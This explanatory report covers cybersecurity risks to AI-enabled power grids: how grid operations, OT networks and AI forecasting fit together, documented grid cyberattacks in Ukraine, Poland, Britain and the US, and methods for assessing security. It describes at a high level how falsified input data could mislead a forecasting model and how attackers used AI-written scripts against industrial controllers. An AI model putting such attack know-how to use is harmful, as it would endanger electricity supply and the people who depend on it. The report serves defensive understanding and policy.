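# Cybersecurity of AI-enabled energy infrastructure, and how its risks are explained to decision-makers

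## What is an AI-enabled energy system, and what would it mean to attack one?

An AI-enabled energy system is an electricity network whose operators rely on machine learning to help run it. Machine learning software finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict or classify, whereas older software follows rules that engineers wrote. Utilities, the companies that deliver power to customers, use machine learning to forecast demand, spot failing equipment, and coordinate rooftop solar panels and batteries. Some are also testing language models, the technology behind chatbots, as assistants to engineers and control-room staff. How much danger this adds depends on what the software can access or control and who acts on its output, both of which depend on how the grid works.

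### Keeping the grid in balance

Power plants generate electricity, and transmission lines carry it over long distances at high voltage, which reduces losses because the same power needs less current. Substations then lower the voltage, and distribution lines take the power to homes and businesses. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts around 75,000 power plants and nearly 80 million kilometres of lines worldwide.

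Power lines store almost no energy. Batteries and reservoirs store some, but generation still has to match consumption from one second to the next, and the grid's frequency shows whether it does. Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, and conventional generators turn in step with it. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy stored in the generators' spinning rotors, so the rotors slow down and the frequency falls. When the plants supply more than customers use, the frequency rises.

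Just after a sudden loss of supply, the frequency falls quickly, at a rate of roughly f × ΔP / 2H. Here f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall as a share of the generating capacity then running, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotors could supply full output. If H is 4 seconds, losing 5% of supply makes the frequency of a 50 Hz grid fall at about 0.3 Hz per second. At that rate, it would take a little over three seconds to reach 49 Hz, where continental European grids start disconnecting customers automatically. Normally the frequency doesn't fall that far, because other plants and batteries respond automatically within seconds, and grid operators pay to keep such reserves ready.

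No human can do that part of the job. People and planning software work further ahead. The day before, the operator forecasts demand for each hour and decides which plants to start, since a large plant may need many hours to warm up. During the day, the operator adjusts the plan to match actual demand.

Tami Wilson, chief financial officer of Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, told reporters in September that demand can shift by about 100 megawatts (MW) when the temperature forecast is off by one degree (Utility Dive, 2026). That is as much as tens of thousands of homes use, and buying emergency power to cover it can cost up to $100,000 an hour, or $1,000 per megawatt-hour, many times an ordinary wholesale price. The utility is now working with Google on AI forecasting. Google's WeatherNext 2 model gives probabilities for the weather up to 15 days ahead, and a custom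 model will account for two man-made lakes big enough to have their own microclimate.

### The computers that run it

Operational technology (OT) refers to computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. In a substation, sensors measure current and voltage, and a protective relay opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a short circuit. A remote terminal unit sends the readings to a control centre, where operators monitor and control remote equipment through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. With it, one person can open a breaker a hundred kilometres away. Sean Burri, an infrastructure engineer at the US utility Dominion Energy, wrote in an opinion piece for Utility Dive that many utilities still run supervisory systems designed decades ago, which cannot handle the fast data streams that modern analytics need.

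A smart grid adds two-way digital communication and automated control, and much of the new equipment sits with customers. Smart meters record consumption at short intervals and report it to the utility, and many also contain a switch for cutting off supply remotely. Distributed energy resources (DERs) are small generators, batteries and controllable loads near customers, such as rooftop solar. *Using AI to unlock the grid*, from Harvard's Salata Institute, covers an event where Gordon van Welie, who led New England's grid operator, described a system of a few hundred large generators turning into one with "millions of things". He expects AI to be fundamental to managing that. These devices also enlarge the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker could enter a system, feed it false input or extract data from it.

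Engineers sort these machines into layers using the Purdue model. Level 0 is the equipment in the field, and Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a joint document by nine security agencies from seven countries, describes where AI fits in these layers. The AI uses below follow its list, which includes both established and potential uses, but most of the grid examples are added here.

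| Purdue level | What a power company has there | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, circuit breakers | Little itself; the devices supply data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Remote terminal units, programmable controllers | Small pre-trained models flag anomalies or help hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operators' screens | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
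| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past readings) | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems, data analysis | Language models and agents support business work; other models look for intruders |

The layers improve security when the utility allows traffic between them only through a few guarded points. An intruder who has taken over an office laptop then still has several barriers to pass before reaching a breaker. CISA and its partners found that predictive models typically run at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, potentially using data exported from the OT network. A demand forecast is harder to assign to a level because it may run on an office server or in a cloud, takes in weather data from outside the company, and influences what the control room does. Household solar equipment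 is even harder to place, since it often reports to its manufacturer over the customer's own internet connection.

### What is routine in 2026 and what is on trial

Utilities now commonly use AI for forecasting and equipment monitoring. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of surveyed utilities used AI to forecast demand, 53% for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring, and 48% for customer service. Predictive maintenance means learning which patterns of temperature, vibration or chemistry tend to come before a failure, so that a crew can replace a transformer part before it breaks. Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities in April 2026 and found a similar pattern, according to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*. Inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management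 were the most mature uses, while planning and system design were less mature.

The reasons for that order are partly financial. Trees that touch power lines cause outages and fires, and Deloitte estimates that investor-owned US utilities spend $10 billion a year on keeping vegetation away from them. Software that finds dangerous branches in drone pictures can pay for itself without connecting to any control system, and the New York Power Authority already uses AI this way.

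ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, gives a longer list in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It includes forecasting renewable output and grid losses, using deep learning to detect and classify faults on transmission lines, and securely pooling energy from DERs. Coordinating DERs means deciding when thousands of batteries should charge or car chargers should pause, so that together they behave like one power plant. Utility Dive reports that utilities already use deep learning for this too. Adoption can be slow even for forecasting, the most familiar use. Power Technology reports that Hydro-Québec tried a neural network on one substation and then researched the method for years.

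Language models are at an earlier stage near the control room, though they are already in use in offices. Santee Cooper, for example, is rolling out several hundred licences for Google's Gemini Enterprise. In a March webinar, the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, showed tools for operators that fairly represent the state of the art, and presented them as demonstrations, prototypes and research trials (EPRI, 2026). One, aLLarMa, lets an operator ask questions about grid alarms in plain English. Its early online version covers a single substation, and its latest additions include "basic suggested actions". Another, Raphson, uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps by themselves, to do grid studies. The agents draft a scope of work for an engineer to approve, then run the simulations and write the report. As EPRI describes them, neither tool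 has authority over live equipment. EPRI also asserts that aLLarMa's design eliminates hallucinations, the confidently worded false statements that language models sometimes produce, but the slides give no test results to support this claim, which is stronger than most developers would make.

Other evidence suggests a faster pace. S&P Global surveyed several industries and found that energy companies had invested in AI agents more rapidly than others, with more emphasis on uses that need little or no human intervention. Investment does not mean the agents are already in use, though, and respondents expected only 43% of the AI projects they had begun in the past year to pay back within 12 months. By contrast, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports from its own survey of energy companies that the sector "is not yet taking full advantage" of AI, and that the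 largest obstacle is a lack of digital skills.

The surveys probably disagree partly because they count different things as "using AI", which can mean anything from a ten-year-old forecasting model to a chatbot that one department bought last month. Regulators don't have a firm count either. In September the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses because the actual extent "remains unclear". We can safely say that predictive models are in daily use across the industry, but it is much harder to establish how far language models have moved from the office towards operations.

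### Why availability and safety come first

Security specialists try to protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or software without permission, and availability means that the system works when someone needs it. In a demand forecasting system, a leak of customers' meter readings compromises confidentiality, a falsified temperature feed compromises integrity, and a server crash when operators need the forecast compromises availability.

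An office can often tolerate a temporary loss of availability. A company that finds malicious software on its payroll server can disconnect the server and have people wait for their payslips. But a utility that disconnects a substation controller may black out a district or leave a line without protection. Even routine security updates can require taking equipment out of service, so utilities delay them until planned maintenance. Relays have to act within a fraction of a second, so a login check or encryption step that slows them down is itself a hazard. This is why OT engineers usually rank availability above confidentiality, and physical safety above both. CISA and its partners use the word "safety" only in this physical sense, to mean preventing harm to people and property.

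The ranking has limits. Relays are designed to disconnect a line to protect equipment and people nearby, so safety can come before availability. Integrity often matters as much as availability, because a control system that keeps operating correctly on false data can do more damage than one that has stopped. Confidentiality matters too. Training a model usually means gathering operating data in one place, and the agencies warn that an attacker who obtains this data can use it to plan an attack with more precisely targeted physical effects.

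### Three meanings of "AI risk to the grid"

When New York's regulators explained their inquiry, they grouped together concerns about hallucinations, biases, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", only some of which involve an attacker. In its 2024 guidelines for critical infrastructure, the US Department of Homeland Security had already separated attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. A forecasting model like Santee Cooper's can illustrate all three.

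An attacker could target the AI system by tampering with the weather data the model uses, so that a freezing morning looks three degrees milder than it will be. If Wilson's figure scales up evenly, the forecast comes out about 300 MW too low and the utility schedules too little generation. The attacker does this without touching a breaker or entering the OT network. Customers don't lose power immediately, because operators see demand climbing past the forecast, call on reserves and buy power at emergency prices. Customers lose supply only if the reserves and the market also run short, which is most likely on mornings when other utilities are short of power too.

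An attack carried out with AI may not depend on the target using AI. For example, intruders could use a language model to write a convincing email to a forecaster, steal a password and lock the forecasting server. They could do the same to a utility that forecasts with a spreadsheet. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidelines also include self-directing malicious software and the compromise of suppliers in this category.

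The model can also fail without an attacker. For example, if its training data come from years when few households had electric cars, it will predict far too little demand on weekday evenings, when many households now charge them. Engineers call this model drift. As conditions move away from the training data, the model becomes less accurate, and the decline continues until someone notices.

Each of these problems has a different remedy. The remedy for tampered inputs is to check where data come from and get a second forecast from an independent source. For a stolen password, it is ordinary account security and tight control of the connections between network layers. For drift, it is monitoring and retraining. The categories can overlap, since an attacker may well use AI to find the false temperatures that would mislead a model most. But someone who hears only that "AI threatens the grid"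 cannot tell which remedy to pay for. This is a small example of framing, the choice of which aspects of a problem to stress and in what words.

The cause is not always obvious to the utility either. A forecast that is 300 MW too low looks much the same in the control room whether a criminal, a broken sensor or an outdated model produced it. To tell these causes apart afterwards, the utility needs records of the model's input data and outputs. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities could not retrace what went into an AI system, what it did and why.

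## What have cyberattacks on energy systems done so far?

Ukraine is the only country where investigators have publicly documented blackouts caused by hackers. The two blackouts whose length is known lasted no more than six hours. Attackers have also wrecked control equipment in Poland, knocked a small British generator offline for four days, and spent months or years inside American networks without switching anything off. None of these attackers is publicly known to have tampered with a machine learning model. They targeted passwords, remote connections and controllers, which power companies have whether or not they use AI.

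### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations belonging to three regional distribution companies, and around 225,000 customers lost power. Months earlier, the attackers had emailed infected Office documents to employees. Once employees opened them, the attackers collected passwords and used them to log in to the control networks through the staff's remote connection, which required only a password. On the day of the attack, they operated the SCADA screens remotely while some operators watched their own cursors move. They also disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so that nobody could close the breakers from the control room, and flooded a call centre with calls.

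Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which took between one and six hours. Opening a breaker does not damage it, so power can return as soon as someone closes it. The control systems took much longer to repair, and the companies ran parts of their networks manually for months.

The second attack came just before midnight on 17 December 2016, at a transmission substation outside Kyiv. It cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption for a little over an hour, until staff again switched the equipment back on manually. This time the attackers didn't have to move a cursor by hand, because they had written malicious software, later named Industroyer, that could send commands in the protocols that grid equipment uses. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the blackout was only meant to be the first step. The software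 also tried to disable protective relays, so that the lines would be unprotected when engineers hurried to restore power. This could have caused physical damage, but it failed because of errors in the code. Had it worked, the outage might have lasted far longer, since a large transformer can take more than a year to replace.

Both attacks are firmly attributed to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six GRU officers with a series of attacks that included the two blackouts. Researchers call their unit Sandworm. No court has tested the charges, but several governments and independent security companies have reached the same conclusion.

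Sandworm tried twice more in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion. In April, Ukraine's computer emergency team and the security company ESET stopped a new version of Industroyer that was scheduled to run at a regional power company's high-voltage substations. A Ukrainian official said that two million people would have lost power. On 10 October, the attackers caused an outage elsewhere, on the same day that Russia launched a mass missile attack on Ukrainian cities and power facilities. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, found that they had entered the server hosting a substation's SCADA software and used the software's own command function to open breakers. Mandiant couldn't establish how they had first entered the company. It published its findings more than a year later and did not give the number of customers affected or the length of the outage. Missiles have done far more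 damage to Ukraine's grid than cyberattacks have.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported a month later that the attackers got in through internet-facing firewalls that allowed remote access without a second proof of identity. At the wind and solar farms, they found controllers with the manufacturer's default passwords. They corrupted the controllers' built-in software and erased files, after which the grid companies could no longer monitor or control the sites.

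The farms kept generating, however, and no customer lost electricity. At the heat plant, where the intruders had been stealing information for months, security software blocked the program meant to erase the plant's computers. The farms' owners had to repair or replace controllers at one site after another.

Almost everyone who has studied the attack blames Russia, but they disagree about which part of the Russian state was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group that the US associates with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence, and *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) also describes the attacks as suspected Sandworm work. CERT Polska suspected that a language model had helped write one of the file-erasing scripts, the one used on the manufacturer.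 Any such help was a minor part of the operation, and the unchanged default passwords helped the attackers far more.

### Four days offline in Britain

The British case is the least documented. The Telegraph reported on 22 August 2026 that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small power plant for four days in July. Stan's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026) reports that two days later the government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but blamed no one and would not name the site. Energy minister Michael Shanks said that nobody had lost power and called the generator "tiny", according to Envirotec's *Iran linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026).

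The Financial Times described the plant as a peaker, which runs only when demand is high, and Stan notes that many of Britain's peakers run for just a few hours a week. If this one normally ran for five hours a week, it would have lost about three hours of generation during its four days offline. A headline such as "Iranian hackers shut down power plant" could therefore describe a brief loss of output from a small backup generator.

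Nobody has published how the attackers got in. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that the devices they reached were also unknown. It is unclear whether the hackers stopped the plant or the owner kept it off while cleaning up. James Griffiths, a former adviser to Britain's signals intelligence agency, said four days might be quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack.

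On 9 December, UK security minister Dan Jarvis said that Iranian state actors had "highly likely" attacked industrial devices around the world in July, disrupting a UK company. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. The month and type of target match the generator incident, but Jarvis didn't name the company. *Britain says Iran highly likely behind cyberattack on UK company* (Sandle, 2026) and *UK says Iranian state actors likely carried out July cyberattack* (Lawless, 2026) both reported that it was unclear whether he meant the same incident. Iran's embassy did not immediately respond, and has rejected earlier accusations as unfounded.

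### The August advisory on Siemens controllers

Three days before the Telegraph's story, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), advisory AA26-231A. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that runs one piece of equipment, such as a pump or a turbine valve. The agencies warned that attackers were searching the internet for exposed Siemens PLCs and using AI to write scripts to attack them. The scripts are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory and program. Energy is one of the six sectors the attackers targeted most.

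The agencies thought the attackers were probably studying particular facilities and testing their tools so that they could cause disruption later. The agencies reported no outage and named no group. They wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools, but gave no measurements and didn't explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. Controlled tests are needed to measure how large that reduction is in practice.

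According to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, Siemens said the U.S. agencies' advisory describes no new vulnerabilities, only new ways to exploit devices that are badly configured or insecurely run. The agencies' advice supports this. They want owners to take controllers off the internet, set passwords, install updates and watch for unexpected commands. Attackers using AI-generated code still can't reach a controller that has no path from the internet unless they first get into the network some other way.

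These reports don't establish that Iran used AI to shut down a British power plant. No official has publicly connected the AI-written scripts to the British generator, and outsiders can't check for a link without knowing what devices the generator used. The US had already blamed "Iranian-affiliated" hackers for attacks on industrial controllers, in FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). In July, attacks on controllers disrupted services in at least 12 states, mainly at water systems. Mueller expressed "medium confidence" to Sabin that the same group was behind the American and British attacks.

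### The United States: access without a blackout

No US power outage has been publicly attributed to a cyberattack. Patrick Miller, who helped write the security rules for the American bulk power system and then enforced them, confirmed this on *Grid cybersecurity*, an episode of the Volts podcast. In Miller's account, most known attackers of US grid companies have broken in, kept their access and done no damage yet. The closest public case to an operational disruption was in March 2019, when someone exploited a known firewall flaw at sPower, a renewable energy company in Utah. The firewalls kept restarting, and the control centre lost contact with wind and solar sites for a few minutes at a time, but the sites continued to generate power.

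Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, is the best-known example of attackers gaining access to systems without disrupting them. Microsoft named the group and exposed its activity in May 2023. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies said that the group had entered the IT networks of organizations in several sectors, including energy, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the purpose as preparing to carry out cyberattacks "in the event of a major crisis or conflict". China denies involvement.

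The group typically gets in through flaws in internet-facing equipment such as routers and firewalls. It then steals administrators' passwords and works with the tools already installed on the network. Because it brings in little malicious software, virus scanners have little to find, and its activity looks much like a technician's. One victim was the municipal utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, which learned of the intrusion when the FBI called in November 2023. Dragos found that the group had been inside for more than 300 days and had taken information on operating procedures and the layout of the grid.

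The agencies inferred the purpose partly from what the group did and didn't take. A small-town utility has few secrets that would interest a foreign government's spies, but its grid layouts are useful to someone planning to disrupt supply. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has yet acted on the suspected intention. To cause a lasting blackout from an office network, the attackers would still have to cross into the OT network, understand the equipment there, and keep it switched off while crews tried to restore it. The attackers in Ukraine managed the first two steps but largely failed to keep the equipment off.

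Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, said that hackers had probably already entered the IT networks of critical infrastructure and were waiting (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). He was particularly worried about small municipal utilities that serve military bases and have "one person working on IT".

### Compared with storms, faults and squirrels

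Ordinary causes of power outages do far more harm than cyberattacks. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average American customer went without power for about 11 hours in 2024, and hurricanes accounted for about 80% of that. In a year without major storms, the average customer loses power for closer to two hours, mostly because of fallen branches, worn-out equipment, vehicles and animals.

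If all 225,000 customers in the 2015 attack had been without power for the full six hours, the total would be roughly 1.35 million customer-hours. The US has about 160 million electricity customers, so 11 hours without power each comes to 1.76 billion customer-hours, or about 1,300 times as much. Even two hours each comes to more than 200 times as much.

| Event | Cause | Who lost power | For how long |
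|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Cyberattack | About 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Cyberattack | About a fifth of the city's consumption | Just over an hour |
| Poland, December 2025 | Cyberattack | Nobody | – |
| Britain, July 2026 | Cyberattack | Nobody | Generator offline for 4 days |
| Texas, February 2021 | Extreme cold | Over 4.5 million homes and businesses | Up to several days |
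| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Gunfire at two substations | About 45,000 customers | Up to 4 days |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Failure to control rising voltage | Most of the mainland of both countries | Mostly under a day |

As a comparison with cyberattacks, the American security researcher Cris Thomas used news reports to count power cuts caused by animals. By January 2017, Thomas had counted more than 1,700, which had affected nearly five million people. Squirrels had caused about half of them. A squirrel that bridges two live parts of a transformer causes a short circuit, and a relay then cuts power to the neighbourhood.

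These comparisons are good evidence about where an outage is likely to come from next year, but weaker evidence about the worst case. Accidents such as those caused by squirrels aren't coordinated, and grid operators keep enough reserves to survive the sudden loss of their largest plant or line, which covers nearly all accidents. An attacker could hit several sites at once on the coldest evening of the year and keep interfering during the repairs. Storms can also cause many failures together, but utilities have a century of practice with those. The North Carolina case suggests that physical attacks also warrant caution, since the shooting at two substations caused a longer outage than any cyberattack whose duration is known.

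### How much can so short a record show?

Statistics can set only a loose upper limit on the frequency of such attacks. Suppose that cyberattacks cause blackouts in a country at random, at a steady average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then e^(−λn), which drops below 5% when λ is greater than about 3/n. Fifteen years without one in the US would therefore make a true rate above one every five years implausible, but one every ten years and one every thousand would both remain plausible. The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. If Volt Typhoon's access is meant for a war, peacetime years without such a blackout are very little evidence of what would happen in wartime.

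Some incidents are also missing from the public record. IET's *Iranian hackers infiltrate and shut down UK power plant* cites a government source who said the British generator was too small for its owner to have a legal duty to notify the government of cyber activity. The public heard nothing for a month. Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress told Muncaster (2026), in *Wake-Up Call for CNI After Iranian Attack Shuts Down UK Power Plant*, that such thresholds could lead the country to underestimate how often attackers succeed against small operators. A plan announced in December will make medium-sized and large British businesses report ransomware, malicious software that locks up data or systems until the victim pays, but it might not cover an attack like July's. Miller told Volts that contacts in Poland have "a long list of things they just haven't published yet".

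Governments have reasons to hide their own operations too. In January 2026, parts of Caracas lost power during the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump hinted that American expertise was responsible, and The New York Times later reported that a cyberattack caused the outage. The US has released no technical account, so this case can't yet provide evidence, as the Ukrainian ones do, of how such attacks work or how long they last.

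Near misses could fill some of the gaps, but people disagree on what counts as one. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, said the December attack had brought the country very close to a blackout, but CERT Polska judged that the grid would have stayed stable even if all the wind and solar farms had stopped. An official estimated that two million people would have lost power in April 2022 if nobody had stopped the attack and everything had worked. The 2016 attack shows how much can go wrong for the attacker.

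In the Ukrainian attack of 2015, the Polish attack and the Siemens campaign, the intruders relied on stolen or default passwords, exposed devices or remote access without two-factor authentication. Utilities know how to fix all of these weaknesses. When attacks cut power in 2015 and 2016, staff restored it quickly because they could still run the grid by hand. Recovery may be slower on a more automated network whose crews have never had to do so.

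There have been too few incidents to estimate the probability of future attacks. In 2024, GAO examined 17 assessments of AI risk that US agencies had prepared for critical infrastructure, and found that only one gave the likelihood of the harms it described. The agencies blamed a 90-day deadline, among other things, while GAO blamed incomplete guidance. Even with more time and better guidance, the agencies would have had only a handful of incidents to estimate from, none of them known to involve an attack on an AI system.

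## How is the security of an energy system assessed?

Assessors have few attacks to learn from, so they check whether a utility follows a standard, how well it manages security, which routes an attacker could take, what the worst outcome would be, and how people and equipment behave in a test. Most of these methods are older than the current wave of AI, and they are better for finding weak passwords than flawed AI models.

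A single example shows the differences. A utility wants a machine learning forecast of demand to influence which power plants it starts the next day. The model runs on a supplier's cloud server, reads a weather feed and past consumption, and sends planners 24 hourly figures each morning. Four things could go wrong:

- Someone falsifies the weather feed.
- Customers' habits change and the model drifts.
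- The supplier updates the model without telling the utility.
- Planners trust the forecast so much that they stop checking it.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | List of systems rated by their effect on the grid; evidence of controls | Findings of compliance or violation |
| IEC 62443 | Map of network zones, with a target security level for each | Gaps between target and actual protection |
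| NISTIR 7628 | Connections between smart grid systems, rated by possible harm | Security requirements for each connection |
| C2M2 | Staff's answers about more than 350 practices | Maturity level from 0 to 3 in ten areas |
| MITRE ATT&CK for ICS | Techniques that real attackers have used | Techniques the utility couldn't stop or detect |
| Attack graphs | Network layout and known software flaws | Ranked routes and the most useful repairs |
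| Consequence-driven engineering | Outcomes the company couldn't tolerate | Changes to equipment and procedures |
| Testbeds and exercises | Copies of real equipment, or a scripted crisis | Observed failures and lessons |

### Compliance with standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes rules for the bulk electric system, which is roughly the network at 100 kilovolts and above plus the larger power plants. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the rules, utilities must follow them by law and can be fined more than $1 million per violation per day. Under NERC's cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, a utility rates its systems as high, medium or low impact, and systems with higher ratings face stricter requirements. The standards cover, among other things, who may log in, how quickly staff install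 security updates, and how they approve changes.

An auditor would first check whether the forecasting server is on the utility's list of devices covered by the CIP standards. It probably isn't, because the standards cover devices whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes, and a bad day-ahead forecast does its harm the next day. Even if the utility chose to protect the server to those standards, the auditor would check access and software versions, and nobody would check the forecasts against actual demand.

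An auditor could also miss the silent update. Utilities have to keep a record of approved software and settings for their more important systems, and investigate departures from it. But a supplier can change a model on its own servers without changing anything in that record, as the consultancy Ampyx Cyber explains in *AI Change Management for Utilities*.

The standards also had gaps unrelated to AI. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), by the congressional auditors at GAO, compared the CIP standards with the general cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standards fully covered access control, only partly covered data security and staff training, and did not cover risk management strategy. FERC has since acted on GAO's recommendations to it.

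IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for industrial control systems. Engineers divide the network into zones of equipment with similar security needs and identify the connections between them. They then choose a target security level for each zone, from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidents and casual misuse, and Level 4 against a skilled, determined attacker with large resources. For the forecast, they would ask how well the utility protects the path from the supplier's server to the scheduling software. This could reveal an unencrypted connection, but even a secure connection can deliver a wrong forecast.

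NIST published its smart grid guidelines, NISTIR 7628, in 2010 and revised them in 2014. Users of the guidelines examine each connection between systems and rate the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. In the example, the weather feed would get a high rating for integrity, which would lead the utility to check that nobody had altered the data in transit. This method therefore comes closest to catching the falsified temperatures, but it would miss a thermometer that someone had warmed with a lamp. It would also miss drift, which involves no altered data.

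### Maturity models

The US Energy Department's Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2) is a self-assessment. Managers and technical staff, often in a one-day workshop, rate how fully their utility carries out each practice, such as keeping an inventory of equipment or rehearsing the response to an incident. To reach a level in one of the ten areas, a utility has to at least largely carry out every practice at that level and below. The results help managers decide what to improve, and repeating the assessment a year later shows whether they have improved it.

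Managers would ask whether the forecasting system has an owner at the utility, whether the supplier's contract includes security terms, and whether the utility has a plan for operating without the system. These questions are useful, and asking about the supplier could reveal the silent updates. But the assessment does not require anyone to test the model, and a utility can earn the top level for managing its equipment without listing a model as part of it. The staff also grade themselves, so an experienced team that knows its weaknesses may score lower than a complacent one.

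### Threat modelling and attack graphs

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system and how. MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of what attackers have done to industrial control systems. It groups techniques by purpose, such as gaining access, blocking the operators' view, or preventing safety equipment from responding. Defenders check whether they would notice each technique. Because the catalogue mostly records past behaviour, it contains plenty about hijacked operator screens but little about weather feeds. MITRE has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems, and CISA and its partners advise security teams to use both.

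An attack graph shows how an attacker could combine individual steps into routes. Each point stands for software that the attacker might take over, and each arrow has an estimated chance of success. In *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) tried two such methods on the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine. One method came from Aalto University in Finland and the other from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

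The Aalto researchers took the published score for how easy each known flaw is to exploit and scaled it to a number *e* between 0 and 1. The chance of taking over a program with several flaws is the chance that at least one of them works:

p = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ)

Ten flaws with a score of 0.3 each give a combined probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The model multiplies the harm at each step by the chance that the attacker gets that far, then adds up the results. To find the most useful repair, the researchers set the scores of all flaws on one device to zero, recalculated, and repeated this for the next device.

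An engineering workstation had 170 known flaws, more than any other device, but fixing them all did nothing to reduce the impact of an attack that reached its final goal, because the workstation wasn't on any route to that goal. Fixing 48 flaws on one of the computers that operators use to control equipment reduced the impact most. This is a good argument for attack graphs, which map the routes an attacker could take, since a team that only counted flaws would have started with the workstation.

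Lockheed Martin's method trains software agents by trial and error to find the best sequence of attack steps. Its top-ranked sequence had three steps, each with a 77% chance of success, so the overall chance was 0.77³, or 46%. But all three steps used the same flaw, so if exploiting it once is enough to complete the whole attack, the overall chance is 77%.

Herttuainen and colleagues concluded that both methods found the attack routes in the incident record, but the evidence for this is weak. The real network layout was never public, so the researchers assumed one. Both teams used it, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers also restricted Lockheed Martin's agents to techniques already associated with Sandworm, the group behind the attack. Even so, the top-ranked route relied on a flaw that was catalogued only in 2016, whereas the real attackers logged in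 with stolen passwords. The study shows that such methods can rank repairs for a given network layout, but not that they would have predicted the attack.

Both methods also gave little weight to the equipment that switches the power. Using the standard flaw scores, the Aalto model calculated an expected impact of zero at the protective relay and the substation controller, because it rated an attacker as very unlikely to reach them, compared with 47 at a database server. These numbers measure the impact on a computer network, so an engineer still has to work out the effect on the electricity supply.

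An attack graph for the forecast could show a route from a stolen supplier password to the scheduling software, if someone had included the supplier's account. It wouldn't show the falsified weather feed, which involves no flaw in the utility's software. It also wouldn't show drift or complacent planners, because neither involves an attacker.

US Energy Department officials told Federal News Network that AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (*Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026).

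### Starting from the consequences

The Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE). Managers and engineers first choose the few events that the company couldn't tolerate, such as losing a large transformer. They assume that a skilled attacker will get in, and work out which equipment the attacker would have to control to cause each event and what information that would take. Then they change the design so that the event can't happen, or at least can't last long. For example, a mechanical device that stops a turbine from spinning too fast works regardless of the commands the computer sends.

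In the example, the engineers would ask whether a bad forecast could lead to a blackout. If the utility has 600 MW of reserves, a forecast that is 300 MW too low probably couldn't cause one by itself. But if four neighbouring utilities buy the same forecast, all five could be 300 MW short on the same freezing morning, a total of 1,500 MW, just when each hopes to buy power from the others.

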